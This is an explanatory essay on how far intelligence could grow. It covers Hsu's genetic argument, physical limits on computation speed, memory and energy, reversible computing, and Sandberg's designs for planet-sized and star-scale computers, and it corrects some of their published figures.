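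A more capable brain made of neurons would still have the limits of cells. Its signals would travel no faster than ours, its thinnest axons would produce false spikes, and every neuron would need mitochondria and a blood supply. Evolution may already have come close to the best that neurons allow. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth told Scientific American that honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals use the same basic circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory of events, although their brains look nothing alike. Unrelated animals may have arrived at the same circuits because there is little left to improve, but they all had to build them from neurons, so the similarity isn't evidence about what other materials allow.

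A brain designed from another material would still face the limits of physics, but not those of cells. Its parts would take up space, its signals couldn't travel faster than light, and heat would disturb its small components. But light travels about 2.5 million times as fast as the fastest nerve signal, and by 2011 transistors were down to 22 nanometres, about a seventh of the width of the thinnest workable axon. Transistors also have a noise problem, because at about 10 nanometres a single stray atom can disrupt them. Engineers, unlike evolution, can respond by switching to a different technology.

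### Hsu's genetic argument

The physicist Stephen Hsu argues in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) that humans could become far more intelligent without any new technology for thinking. His argument is based on genetic variants, the places in the genome where people differ.

He starts from evidence that differences in tested intelligence are largely genetic among people who grew up in good conditions. Test scores correlate at 0.77 between identical twins raised apart, based on 87 pairs, but at only 0.05 between unrelated children adopted into the same family. This doesn't hold for every environment. Raw test scores have risen by as much as 30 points, or two standard deviations, in about a century, which is far too fast for genetic change.

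Hsu then estimates that about 10,000 variants affect intelligence, each very slightly, and that their effects roughly add up. Inheriting them is like tossing 10,000 coins, where each head is a variant that raises intelligence. The average number of heads is 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, so someone with 10,000 heads would be 100 standard deviations above average. Nobody has come close, because the odds of getting that many heads are minuscule. Hsu puts the mathematician John von Neumann, famous for his quick mind, at perhaps six standard deviations above average.

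The figure of 100 standard deviations assumes that the two versions of each variant are equally common, but Hsu's data suggest that the unfavourable version is usually rarer, with a frequency of 10–20%. At 10%, the average person carries 1,000 unfavourable versions with a standard deviation of 30, so losing all of them would be a gain of about 33 standard deviations. At 20%, the gain would be 50. The estimate of 10,000 variants is also uncertain, because it comes from unpublished data on several thousand people in which, Hsu says, the noise was somewhat larger than the signal. With a tenth as many variants, the possible gain would be about a third as large.

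His best evidence comes from breeding. After more than 100 generations of selection, the oil content of two lines of maize differed by about 32 times the original standard deviation. Farm chickens lay almost one egg a day, compared with about one a month for wild chickens.

### Would the effects keep adding up?

Hsu has a good explanation of why genetic effects look additive in people alive today. If two unfavourable gene variants each have a frequency of 10%, they occur together only 1% of the time, so any special effect of the combination contributes little to the differences between people. He accepts that genes interact in complicated ways inside every organism. But effects that are additive within six standard deviations of the average may not be additive at 30, which no one has ever reached.

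Hsu's own example of chickens shows how his argument can fail. A hen takes about 25 hours to form an egg, so once breeders had raised the laying rate about 30-fold, they could raise it little further, however many favourable variants remained. The maize shows that a trait can change a great deal before it reaches such a limit. Nobody knows where the limit on intelligence is, but thin axons, slow signals and crowded white matter are likely to impose one.

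Genetic changes that raise intelligence might also have side effects. *EEG Correlates of Verbal and Perceptual Reasoning* notes that no gene codes for intelligence as such, and that the genes involved affect how the brain develops. A variant that thickened axons, for example, would speed up signals but also use space and energy. If natural selection made the unfavourable versions rare, as in Hsu's account, many of them are probably just harmful, and a person without them might be healthier as well as cleverer. This reasoning applies less to variants that have stayed common, perhaps because each version has some advantage.

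Geneticists also can't yet identify most of the variants. In 2014, Hsu predicted that they would be able to determine a person's level of cognitive ability from their genome within ten years, and that this would take data on about a million people. *EEG Correlates of Verbal and Perceptual Reasoning*, from 2026, still relies on a 2017 analysis of 78,308 people, which brought the number of implicated genes to 52. The variants found in that analysis account for barely 5% of the variation in intelligence. Geneticists have made more progress on height, which Hsu treats as a similar trait. In 2022, Loïc Yengo and colleagues used data on 5.4 million people to find about 12,000 variants that explain some 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry. This makes Hsu's figure of 10,000 more plausible, but intelligence is harder to measure than height.

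Weak genetic prediction mainly limits what people can achieve in practice. Physics doesn't forbid one person from having all the favourable variants, which exist even if nobody can find them. But until geneticists know which variants matter, nobody can test how their effects combine.

### How much room is left

Hofman's figure of 1.5 times our capacity and Hsu's 33 standard deviations measure different things. Hofman asks how much a brain could gain by growing. Most differences in ability between people have little to do with brain volume, and some may come from better wiring. Two studies in 2009 found higher IQ or better working memory in people whose brain areas communicate more directly, although one tested only 29 people and neither shows which causes which. Hofman's models leave out such improvements. Hsu's calculation counts genetic variants and ignores the limits that space, energy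 and noise place on what a brain can do with them. It gives good reason to think that no one has yet had the best possible human brain, but how much better that brain would be is a guess.

According to *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, humans have roughly twice as many cortical neurons as other great apes, in the same layers and with the same proportions of cell types. By Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues' scaling for primates, a brain with twice as many neurons as ours would weigh about 3 kilograms, which is still within Hofman's limit. So biology seems to leave room for about one more step like the one from ape to human. Nobody knows whether it would bring as large a gain, and the neurons would have to communicate over longer distances. Laughlin doubts that there is any hard limit on brain function, but expects each addition to bring less benefit than the last.

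## Physical limits on speed, memory and energy

A mind made of another material could avoid the limits of axons, but some limits apply to every material. A system's energy limits how fast it can change. Its energy and size together limit how much information it can hold, and temperature sets the least heat it gives off when it erases information. Physicists can calculate these limits without knowing the system's design, so they can check whether physics allows at least part of what a "greater mind" would need.

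### Energy and speed

To flip a bit, a physical system has to move into a state that a measurement can reliably tell apart from the one before. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for this. In the 1990s, Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy *E* needs at least

*t* = *h*/4*E*,

where *h* is Planck's constant (6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds) and *E* is the energy above the lowest that the system can have. The system can therefore make at most 4*E*/*h* changes per second. One joule, roughly the energy it takes to lift an apple by a metre, allows 6 × 10³³.

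The proof is short. A quantum system that changes doesn't have one definite energy but a combination of several, each with its own probability. Each part of the combination behaves like the hand of a clock, and a part with energy *Eₙ* turns through an angle *x* = 2π*Eₙt*/*h* in time *t*. The system reaches a fully distinguishable state when all the hands, weighted by their probabilities, cancel out. At that moment the weighted averages of cos *x* and sin *x* are both zero. For any angle *x* of zero or more,

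cos *x* ≥ 1 − (2/π)(*x* + sin *x*).

Taking the weighted average of each side gives

0 ≥ 1 − 4*Et*/*h*,

so *t* can't be less than *h*/4*E*.

Some sources give the limit as 2*E*/*h*, which is half as fast. Both figures are correct, but they apply to different kinds of change. If a system cycles through *N* distinguishable states at a steady pace, its highest possible rate is

*N*/(*N* − 1) × 2*E*/*h* changes per second.

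A bit that flips back and forth has two states, so its limit is 4*E*/*h*. With ten states the limit is about 2.2*E*/*h*, and as the number of states grows it approaches 2*E*/*h*. The physicist Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) gives the limits for two states and for very many states as 2*E*/πħ and *E*/πħ, where ħ is *h*/2π.

Sharing the energy among many parts doesn't raise the total number of operations per second. If a hundred logic gates each have a hundredth of the energy, each runs at a hundredth of the speed.

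The limit depends on the energy a system holds, not the energy it uses up. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd gives the example of an atomic nucleus whose spin stores a bit. When a magnetic field flips the spin, the interaction has to contain energy, but none of it has to turn into heat. By this limit alone, 10¹⁷ changes per second would need only 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, about what one electron gains from a 100-volt supply. Brains and computers have far more energy than that, so something else must limit their speed.

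### Energy, size and memory

A system that can be in 2ⁿ distinguishable states can store *n* bits. Physicists express the number of states as entropy, *S*, and a system with a maximum entropy of *S* can store *S*/(*k* ln 2) bits, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). In 1981 Jacob Bekenstein argued that a system with energy *E* that fits inside a sphere of radius *R* can hold at most

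2π*RE*/(ħ*c* ln 2) bits,

where *c* is the speed of light. If we count all the energy in the system's mass, this is about 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits for each kilogram and each metre of radius.

Bekenstein's argument uses a black hole:

1. An object with entropy *S* falls into a black hole, and its entropy disappears from the outside world.
2. Total entropy can't decrease, so the black hole's own entropy must rise by at least *S*.
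3. A black hole's entropy is proportional to the area of its surface. Energy *E* falling into a hole of radius *r* therefore raises its entropy by 4π*krE*/ħ*c*.
4. The hole has to be about as large as the object to swallow it, so *r* is about *R*, and *S* can't be more than about 4π*kRE*/ħ*c*.

Lowering the object gently to the edge of the hole before letting go adds less energy to it. The same reasoning then gives half the value in step 4, and dividing that by *k* ln 2 gives Bekenstein's formula.

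This argument isn't a complete proof. William Unruh and Robert Wald replied in 1982 that radiation near the hole would push the object upwards, protecting the second law of thermodynamics even if Bekenstein's bound were false. In 2008 Horacio Casini derived a version of the bound from quantum field theory without using black holes, which gives it better support.

For an object with the mass and size of a human brain, the Bekenstein bound on information is about 2.4 × 10⁴² bits. At 4.7 bits per synapse, the brain's synapses store at most about 5 × 10¹⁵ bits. The gap is a poor guide to how much better a memory could be, because only black holes reach the bound and ordinary matter stays far below it.

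### The cost of erasing a bit

John von Neumann speculated that every step of a computation must give off some heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that only some steps need to. Suppose a memory cell might contain 0 or 1, and a machine resets it to 0 whatever it contained. The cell had two possible states and now has one, so its entropy has fallen by *k* ln 2. The second law requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least as much, and at temperature *T* this means releasing heat of at least

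*kT* ln 2.

At room temperature (300 kelvin), erasing one bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. This minimum is lower in colder surroundings, but a refrigerator doesn't help, because it uses at least as much energy as it saves.

Some philosophers of physics think the derivation is less secure than it looks. Norton (2013), in *Author's Reply to Landauer Defended*, maintains that every attempt to demonstrate the principle has failed. He objects that one well-known set of proofs permits processes that would break the second law. Even if he is right, that doesn't show that a bit can be erased with less heat. Experiments also fit the limit. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues stored a bit in the position of a microscopic glass bead, which a laser held on one side or the other of a trap. When they erased the bit more slowly, the heat released fell towards *kT* ln 2. One experiment can't rule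 out a method that releases less heat, but nobody has found one.

### A one-kilogram computer

Lloyd applied the limits on speed and memory to an imaginary computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, which he called the "ultimate laptop". By *E* = *mc*², its mass is equivalent to 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules, or about 21 million tonnes of TNT. If all this energy went into computing, the highest speed would be

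4 × (9.0 × 10¹⁶)/(6.63 × 10⁻³⁴) = 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

Bekenstein's bound would allow this computer about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Lloyd instead estimated how many bits a kilogram could store in a litre without collapsing into a black hole. Matter has the most possible states when it has all turned into radiation, so he worked out the properties of a litre of radiation with this energy:

1. Radiation in a volume *V* has energy *E* = π²*V*(*kT*)⁴/15ħ³*c*³, which gives a temperature of 5.9 × 10⁸ kelvin. Lloyd often rounds this to a billion.
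2. Its entropy is 4*E*/3*T*, or 2.0 × 10⁸ joules per kelvin.
3. Dividing by *k* ln 2 gives 2.1 × 10³¹ bits.

He counted only photons, but even 10,000 times as many types of particle would increase the memory only tenfold.

Each bit could flip about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ times per second, or roughly ten billion times in the time light takes to cross the computer. The computer's parts would therefore do nearly all their work without waiting for signals from the other side.

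Compressing the kilogram into a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres would bring its parts much closer together. The hole could perform the same number of operations per second, but it would store only 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits and would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Nobody knows whether it could carry out a useful computation in that time, because this depends on whether the information that went in comes out again, and on quantum gravity, for which physicists don't yet have a theory.

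No known material could contain the litre of radiation, because its pressure would be about 3 × 10¹⁹ pascals, more than a thousand times the pressure at the centre of the Sun. Lloyd (2001), in *HOW FAST, HOW SMALL, AND HOW POWERFUL?*, calls such difficulties "packaging problems" and compares the computer to a thermonuclear explosion.

Lloyd also assumes that protons and neutrons can turn entirely into radiation. No experiment has shown this happening to ordinary matter by itself. It would happen if half of the computer's one kilogram were antimatter.

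Errors also limit speed, because the computer would have to get rid of the information about them, which gives off heat. By Lloyd's calculation, its surface could radiate away a little under 10⁴¹ bits per second. At 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, it could handle only about one error in every ten billion operations. Even then it would give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun, and would need to take in as much energy to keep running. Lloyd concludes that a computer would have to run well below the maximum speed.

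### One bit per atom

A less extreme computer would leave its atoms intact and store one bit on each. Tegmark puts this at about 10²⁵ bits per kilogram, and estimates that the atoms could perform 5 × 10⁴⁰ operations per second if they communicated by electromagnetic radiation. Lloyd gives similar figures, based on about 10¹⁵ operations per second for each bit. His 2002 Edge talk, *The Computational Universe*, gives only 10²⁴ bits because he was rounding from Avogadro's number, the number of atoms in 12 grams of carbon. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms.

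| One kilogram of matter | Bits stored | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Turned into radiation, in one litre | 2.1 × 10³¹ | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Compressed into a black hole | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Ordinary matter, one bit per atom | about 10²⁵ | about 5 × 10⁴⁰ |

Tegmark describes Lloyd as optimistic that practical limits are not far from the ultimate ones. That optimism is more reasonable for memory than for speed. A computer that stores one bit per atom would fall short of Lloyd's memory limit by a factor of about two million, and of his speed limit by a factor of ten billion. Lloyd also says the memory limit may be easier to approach.

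In 2016 physicists at Delft University of Technology stored about 8,000 bits in the positions of single atoms. A computer that stored 10²³ bits in a kilogram of atoms would take more than 3,000 years to read them one after another at 10¹² bits per second, so it would need an enormous number of parallel connections. If it ran at full speed and every operation erased a bit at room temperature, it would also give off 1.4 × 10²⁰ watts, more than 800 times the power of the sunlight reaching Earth. To run at that speed, it would therefore have to perform almost all its operations without erasing bits.

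### How close the brain comes

Landauer's limit allows a more useful comparison with the brain. At body temperature (310 kelvin), *kT* ln 2 is 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts could pay for at most

20/(2.97 × 10⁻²¹) = 6.7 × 10²¹ erasures per second.

Carlsmith estimates that matching the brain would take 10¹³–10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The limit of 6.7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second on 20 watts is 67,000 to 670 million times larger, but erasures and FLOPs are different units, so this ratio doesn't measure the brain's inefficiency. Each erasure requires a minimum amount of energy, whereas the number of bits a FLOP erases depends on the circuit. At Carlsmith's figure of about 500 bits erased per FLOP, 20 watts could power at most 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 130 to 1.3 million times his estimate for the brain. A different circuit could do the same calculation and erase fewer bits, or even none.

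The brain's rate also depends on what we count. In *Natural Intelligence*, Lloyd and Reilly (2025) count an event each time a neurotransmitter, a molecule that carries signals across a synapse, is released or binds to a receptor. They assume 10¹¹ neurons that each fire ten times per second and have 1,000 synapses, with 10,000 molecules released per synapse, which gives 10¹⁹ events per second. Their firing rate is far above the average that Carlsmith accepts, but they assume fewer synapses, so their total of 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second matches the top of his range.

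| What counts as one operation | Rate in the brain, per second | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Information in trains of spikes | a few × 10¹² | Lloyd and Reilly |
| A spike reaching a synapse | 10¹³–10¹⁵ | Carlsmith |
| A bit processed (a rough guess) | 10¹⁵ | Lloyd |
| A neuron or synapse firing | 10¹⁵–10¹⁸ | Lloyd and Reilly |
| Release or binding of a neurotransmitter molecule | 10¹⁹ | Lloyd and Reilly |

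These figures for the brain differ by a factor of several million, so anyone who says that a machine is a million times faster than a brain has to say which operations they are counting.

Individual molecules in the brain work fairly close to Landauer's limit. Lloyd and Reilly put the energy of one neurotransmitter binding at about half an electronvolt, which is 27 times the limit of *kT* ln 2 at body temperature. Nobody has shown that each binding erases exactly one bit, so this is only a comparison of energies. But it suggests that a new design that also processed information with molecules that bind and release couldn't save a great deal of energy on each event. To save more, it would have to use fewer events for the same thought or avoid erasing information.

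Lloyd and Reilly also estimate that all life on Earth performs 10³³–10³⁵ molecular operations per second. A kilogram of matter at Tegmark's atom-scale limit would perform at least 500,000 times as many, though most of life's operations keep cells alive and aren't involved in thinking.

### Computing without erasing

A reversible computer avoids Landauer's limit by never discarding information. Some ordinary operations, such as NOT, are reversible. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its input can always be worked out from its output. An ordinary AND gate loses information because it gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an output of 0 could have come from 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0.

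The Toffoli gate solves this by keeping its inputs. It takes three bits, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it becomes the AND of the first two. Lloyd shows that Toffoli gates can also perform NOT and copy a bit, which together with AND is enough to build any logical operation.

A computer that never erases anything fills up with intermediate results. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed how to remove them without erasing them. The computer works out its answer, copies it to blank memory, and then runs every step backwards until the intermediate results are gone. This takes about twice as many steps, and a long calculation may need a lot of extra memory, but no step has to release heat.

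A reversible mind would still use energy to correct its errors. When heat or a stray particle flips a bit, the computer can detect and correct the mistake, but this leaves a record of the error in memory. Once the memory is full, the computer must erase that record, which releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat per bit. If a one-kilogram atom-scale computer at room temperature could get rid of 1,000 watts of heat, it could erase up to 3.5 × 10²³ bits per second. At 5 × 10⁴⁰ operations per second, and with just one bit to erase per error, it could tolerate only one error in about 10¹⁷ operations.

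Taking in information from the outside world similarly requires energy. A being that keeps learning will eventually fill any finite memory and have to overwrite old information to store anything new. It can't free memory by running backwards, because it can't make the outside world run backwards too. However, the minimum energy required is very small. A being that took in a billion bits per second and later erased them all would need only 3 × 10⁻¹² watts for this at body temperature. Dealing with errors is therefore likely to take much more energy than perception.

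### The extra cost of speed

Landauer's limit is the cost of erasing a bit very slowly, and reversible operations are also free of heat only if they happen very slowly. An electronic circuit shows why. A wire that stores charge has a capacitance *C*, and an ordinary chip charges it by suddenly applying a voltage *V* through a resistance *R*. This turns ½*CV*² of energy into heat. If the voltage instead rises gradually over a time *t* much longer than *RC*, the current is *CV*/*t*, and the heat is

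(*CV*/*t*)² × *R* × *t* = (*RC*/*t*) × *CV*².

Taking 100 times *RC* to charge the wire therefore cuts the heat to 2% of the usual amount, and doubling that time halves the heat.

Many slow parts can therefore do the same work as a few fast ones with less heat. If a machine runs at half speed, it does half as many operations per second and wastes half as much energy on each, so its power falls to a quarter. Two such machines do the original amount of work with half the power. But this helps only if the machines can divide the work, so a mind that has to finish a long chain of reasoning quickly must produce the extra heat.

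Erasing a bit quickly also produces extra heat. For slow erasures, the heat above *kT* ln 2 is roughly inversely proportional to the time taken, as in the circuit. In 2023 Alberto Rolandi, Paolo Abiuso and Martí Perarnau-Llobet calculated that this extra heat per bit can be lower if many bits interact while a machine erases them. The largest reductions need interactions that reach across the whole system, which are hard to build.

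Since the 1990s, engineers have built circuits that use these ideas, and Lloyd reports considerable reductions in heat. Progress since then has been slow. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing reported that a test chip had recovered some of the energy its circuits would normally lose. This was a small-scale demonstration, still far from a reversible computer that could replace an ordinary one.

### What the limits prove

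A machine that obeys these limits may still be impossible. The limits prevent a kilogram of matter from performing 10⁵² operations per second, and other laws might prevent it from performing 10⁵⁰, or even 10⁴⁰. Lloyd's litre of radiation, for example, obeys the limits on speed and memory, but it would blow itself apart in less than a billionth of a second unless something held it together.

Lloyd points out that some small quantum computers already flip a bit in the shortest time that physics allows for the energy of the interaction that flips it. Nearly all the machine's energy is in the mass of its atoms and does no computing, so the machine as a whole is far slower than its total energy would allow.

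Ordinary chips also use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, performs about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit FLOPs per second and uses about 1,000 watts. If each FLOP erases 500 bits, the chip uses about 150,000 times the minimum energy at room temperature.

Physics sets no general limit on speed, memory or energy at the human level, but how far the limits lie above that level varies a great deal. A machine that used the brain's 20 watts at body temperature and erased as many bits per operation as an ordinary circuit could do at most about a million times the brain's work, and perhaps only 130 times. To go much further, it would need more power, fewer erasures for the same work, or a better way of thinking.

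Even enormous speed doesn't make every problem easy. In Ashby's blind search, with 50 options for each symbol, a machine that tests a billion strings per second can get through all the strings of nine symbols in a year. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, running at its maximum speed and testing one string per operation, would get through all the strings of 34 symbols in the same time. Those strings are less than four times as long, although the computer would be more than 10⁴¹ times as fast. Lloyd calculates that all the matter in the observable universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang, too few to test every string of 71 symbols.

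## How large a single mind could be

More matter can store more bits and do more operations, but a very large machine may be too spread out to work as one mind. Signals take time to cross it, the heat from its whole volume has to leave through its surface, and the links between its parts take up space. Sandberg's *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999) works out these limits for computers the size of a planet or larger and sketches three hypothetical machines.

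### Signal delays

The signal-delay ratio compares the time a signal takes to cross a system with the time of one local processing step:

*S* = *L*/*vt*,

where *L* is the system's length, *v* is the speed of its signals and *t* is the time of one step. Sandberg takes a brain length of 0.1 metres, a signal speed of 100 metres per second and a step of one millisecond, which gives an *S* of about 1. For a microprocessor of 1999 it was between 0.001 and 0.01.

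If *S* is well below 1, every part can get information from every other part before its next step. If *S* is a billion, a part that needs information from the far side must wait a billion steps or continue without it.

Sandberg's later essay, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, turns this into a limit on size. Light takes 2*R*/*c* to cross a ball of radius *R*. For the signal to arrive within one step, 2*R*/*c* can't be more than *t*, so

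*R* ≤ *tc*/2.

If one part has to send a request and receive the answer within the same step, signals must cover the distance twice, and the limit falls to *tc*/4.

For a mind, the relevant step is the time it takes to bring its information together, which is much longer than a single neuron's step. Sandberg puts this at hundreds of milliseconds for humans. A mind that took 0.1 seconds could be up to 30,000 kilometres across, more than twice the diameter of the Earth. If it ran a million times faster, each step would last only 0.1 microseconds, and it could be at most 30 metres across. In general, a synchronised mind's diameter multiplied by its number of steps per second can't exceed the speed of light.

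| Time for one step | Largest diameter | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 picosecond (10⁻¹² s) | 0.3 mm | a grain of sand |
| 1 nanosecond (10⁻⁹ s) | 30 cm | a desktop computer |
| 0.1 microseconds | 30 m | an office building |
| 0.1 seconds | 30,000 km | 2.4 times the Earth |
| 1,000 seconds | 300 million km | the Earth's orbit |
| 100,000 years | 100,000 light-years | the Milky Way |

Bennett (2026), in *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness*, derives a similar limit for a single conscious moment. If the moment lasts a time *θ* and signals travel at speed *v*, the diameter of the system can't be more than

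*D* = *κvθ*,

where *κ* depends on which parts have to exchange signals. If every part exchanges signals with a central hub, *κ* is 1. If every part has to exchange signals directly with every other, *κ* is ½. At the speed of light, these match Sandberg's limits of *tc*/2 and *tc*/4 for the radius.

For other networks, *κ* is half the number of links between the two parts furthest apart in the network. In a chain of 21 parts that each exchange signals only with their neighbours, the ends are 20 links apart, so *κ* is 10 and the chain can be ten times as long as the hub design allows. The limit therefore depends on how much of the system has to communicate within one moment, and nobody knows this for minds in general. Bennett's paper has not been peer reviewed, and its assumption that everything in a unified experience must be physically present at one instant is disputed.

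Random delays slightly lower the size limit. Bennett simulated up to 80 parts arranged in a circle, with messages delayed by an average of up to 2% of the moment. The size at which half the moments failed was up to 14% below the theoretical limit when the parts communicated through a hub, and up to 17% below it when they communicated directly.

### Heat

When a ball doubles in radius, its volume grows eightfold but its surface only fourfold. If each cubic metre gives off *P* watts, the whole ball produces (4/3)π*R*³*P*. A surface at temperature *T* can radiate at most 4π*R*²σ*T*⁴, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. Setting the two equal gives the largest radius that can cool itself this way:

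*R* = 3σ*T*⁴/*P*.

*Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* takes 3,600 kelvin as the highest temperature at which molecular matter stays solid. At that temperature, a ball that produced 100 watts of heat per cubic centimetre, like a very hot computer chip, could have a radius of only 29 centimetres. If it produced heat at the human brain's rate of about 14,300 watts per cubic metre, its radius could reach 2 kilometres. No brain would survive that temperature, though. At body temperature the same calculation gives 11 centimetres, not much more than the 7-centimetre radius of a ball with the volume of a human brain.

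A planet-sized computer with a radius of 6,000 kilometres could give off only about 5 watts of heat per cubic metre even at 3,600 kelvin, which is 3,000 times less than the brain. One solution is to run it slowly, since a reversible machine at about 3% of full speed gives off only a thousandth of the heat. In the essay's example, quantum dot circuits, which store bits in the positions of electrons in tiny islands of semiconductor, could fill a ball with a radius of about 460 metres at full speed. At 3% speed the radius could be 460 kilometres. This larger machine would have a billion times as many circuits, so it would do about 30 million times as much work even though each circuit ran more slowly.

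The machine would also be less unified. Its slower pace would allow each synchronised region to be about 30 times as wide, but the whole machine would be 1,000 times as wide, so it would contain more than 30,000 times as many separate regions.

Pipes can carry heat out of the interior, but they take up space that circuits could use. In the essay's model, the share of a large ball left for computing falls in inverse proportion to its radius. For a ball one kilometre in radius running at full speed, the essay gives this share as about 0.1%, but its equation gives about 0.5%. At 3% of full speed the share is 86%, so the slower ball would do more than five times as much computing in total.

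Even memory that does no computing produces heat, because the machine has to correct its errors. Sandberg cites an estimate that molecular memory could hold about 5 × 10²¹ bits per cubic centimetre. Suppose stray particles and faults flip each bit once every million seconds, or about 12 days. At room temperature, erasing the record of each error at the Landauer limit would give off 14 watts per cubic metre, and the largest ball of this memory that could radiate the heat away would have a radius of about 100 metres. A ball with a radius of 9,000 kilometres would need each bit to go about 3,000 years between flips. The essay concludes that planet-sized computers would have to use reversible computing or consist mostly of storage.

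### Wiring

If each part of a machine of radius *r* has a fixed number of long-distance links, the number of links grows with the machine's volume, as *r*³. The average length of a link grows in proportion to *r*, so the links need a volume proportional to *r*⁴ and eventually crowd out everything else. White matter takes up a larger share of bigger primate brains for a similar reason. If every part had its own link to every other part, the number of links alone would grow as *r*⁶.

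Sandberg reduces the problem by keeping most links short, as the brain does. In his small-world network, each processing node has 100 links, and only 1% of them are long. Each link has a cross-section of 10⁻¹⁴ square metres, the area of a square a tenth of a micrometre wide. With these figures, the links would fill more than half the volume of any ball with a radius above about 4 kilometres. Well beyond that size, doubling the radius gives only four times as many nodes, because links take up almost all the extra space.

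### Zeus, a diamond planet

Sandberg's first design, Zeus, is a nearly solid ball of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and about 1.8 times Earth's mass. A surrounding shield protects it from radiation and holds radiators, and fusion reactors outside the shield supply its power.

Gravity keeps Zeus from being much larger. The pressure at the centre of a ball of uniform density *ρ* and radius *R* is 2π*Gρ*²*R*²/3, where *G* is the gravitational constant. Sandberg estimates that chemical bonds in diamond fail at about 1.6 × 10¹¹ pascals, which gives a maximum radius of 9,760 kilometres. This estimate is rough. Physicists have since compressed diamond to more than ten times that pressure for a few billionths of a second without changing its crystal structure, but circuits made from it might fail at much lower pressures. A ball of half the density could have twice the radius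 and four times the mass, but signals would take twice as long to cross it.

Each node of Zeus takes one picosecond per step. Sandberg makes each node 0.3 millimetres across so that *S* is 1 within it. The long links average 12,000 kilometres, and the links need about 2,200 times as much space as the nodes. He therefore puts the nodes in an outer layer about 1,350 metres thick, like the cortex of a brain, and fills the interior with links.

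Sandberg's number of nodes doesn't fit these dimensions. The layer has a volume of about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ cubic metres and each node has a volume of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹, so a recalculation gives

(1.4 × 10¹⁸)/(2.7 × 10⁻¹¹) = 5 × 10²⁸ nodes.

The paper gives the number of nodes in Zeus as 5 × 10³⁷. That can't be right, because even a ball made entirely of nodes, with no wires, would contain only about 10³². The same mistake makes the paper's speed of 10⁴⁹ operations per second too high. At one operation per node per picosecond, Zeus would perform about 5 × 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Tegmark estimates that one kilogram of ordinary matter could reach that speed if every atom worked at its limit. But a node could contain many smaller processors, and Sandberg thinks this could raise the total by a factor of up to 10¹².

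Zeus would run at 4 kelvin, where erasing a bit releases very little heat. But at that temperature its surface would radiate only about 10¹⁰ watts into space, which is at 3 kelvin. That is enough to remove the heat from 2.6 × 10³² erasures per second, or one for every 200 million operations, so almost all of its operations would have to be reversible.

Communication makes this harder. Sandberg uses a minimum energy of *kT* for each bit sent through a noisy link. With the corrected number of nodes, each link in Zeus could carry only about 70 bits per second if all of that energy turned into heat. He expects the machine to recover most of the energy, which would raise the limit.

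### Uranos, a swarm around a star

The second design, Uranos, avoids the problem of pressure because its parts orbit the Sun separately. It is a kind of Dyson sphere, the physicist Freeman Dyson's proposal that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with solar collectors. In Uranos, collectors and computers orbit at the Earth's distance from the Sun. They use about 1.7 × 10²⁶ kilograms of matter, which is everything in the solar system outside the Sun except hydrogen and helium.

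That much matter could make 2–6 × 10³³ nodes like those of Zeus, depending on whether they were as dense as diamond or water. With that many nodes, Uranos would perform 2–6 × 10⁴⁵ operations per second. The paper gives 10³⁹ nodes and 10⁵¹ operations per second, so its figures again look far too high.

Uranos has much more power than Zeus. Sandberg gives Uranos 3 × 10²⁵ watts, although his assumed efficiency of 30% would give about four times as much from the Sun's full output. At Uranos's temperature of 395 kelvin, the lower figure is enough for 7.9 × 10⁴⁵ bit erasures per second. This is about 3 × 10¹³ times as many as Zeus can perform, and the paper's figure of 10²² times is incorrect. With the corrected figures, Uranos could erase at least one bit for every operation, so it wouldn't need reversible computing unless each node contained many processors.

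The parts of Uranos are so far apart, however, that a signal between two of them takes 660 seconds (11 minutes) on average. Each node could take 6.6 × 10¹⁴ steps in that time. The amount of matter in the solar system and the power of the Sun limit how far Uranos could grow.

### Chronos, a ball of nuclear matter

The third design, Chronos, is meant to shorten the delays by packing matter as densely as possible. Its builders would collapse half of a globular cluster, a dense group of hundreds of thousands of stars, into a ball of quark matter with a radius of 100 kilometres. Nuclear reactions take about 4 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds, so Sandberg estimates that Chronos could perform 10⁸⁵ operations per second.

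But Chronos would be a black hole. Its mass is 5 × 10³⁵ kilograms, about 250,000 times the mass of the Sun, and a body with that mass collapses if its radius is less than

2*GM*/*c*² ≈ 740,000 kilometres.

Sandberg relied on rapid rotation to keep so much mass from collapsing. A spinning body can avoid a horizon only if its angular momentum is greater than *GM*²/*c*. For Chronos, matter about 100 kilometres from the centre would have to move at roughly 3,700 times the speed of light. Physics therefore rules out Chronos, while Zeus and Uranos may only be very hard to build.

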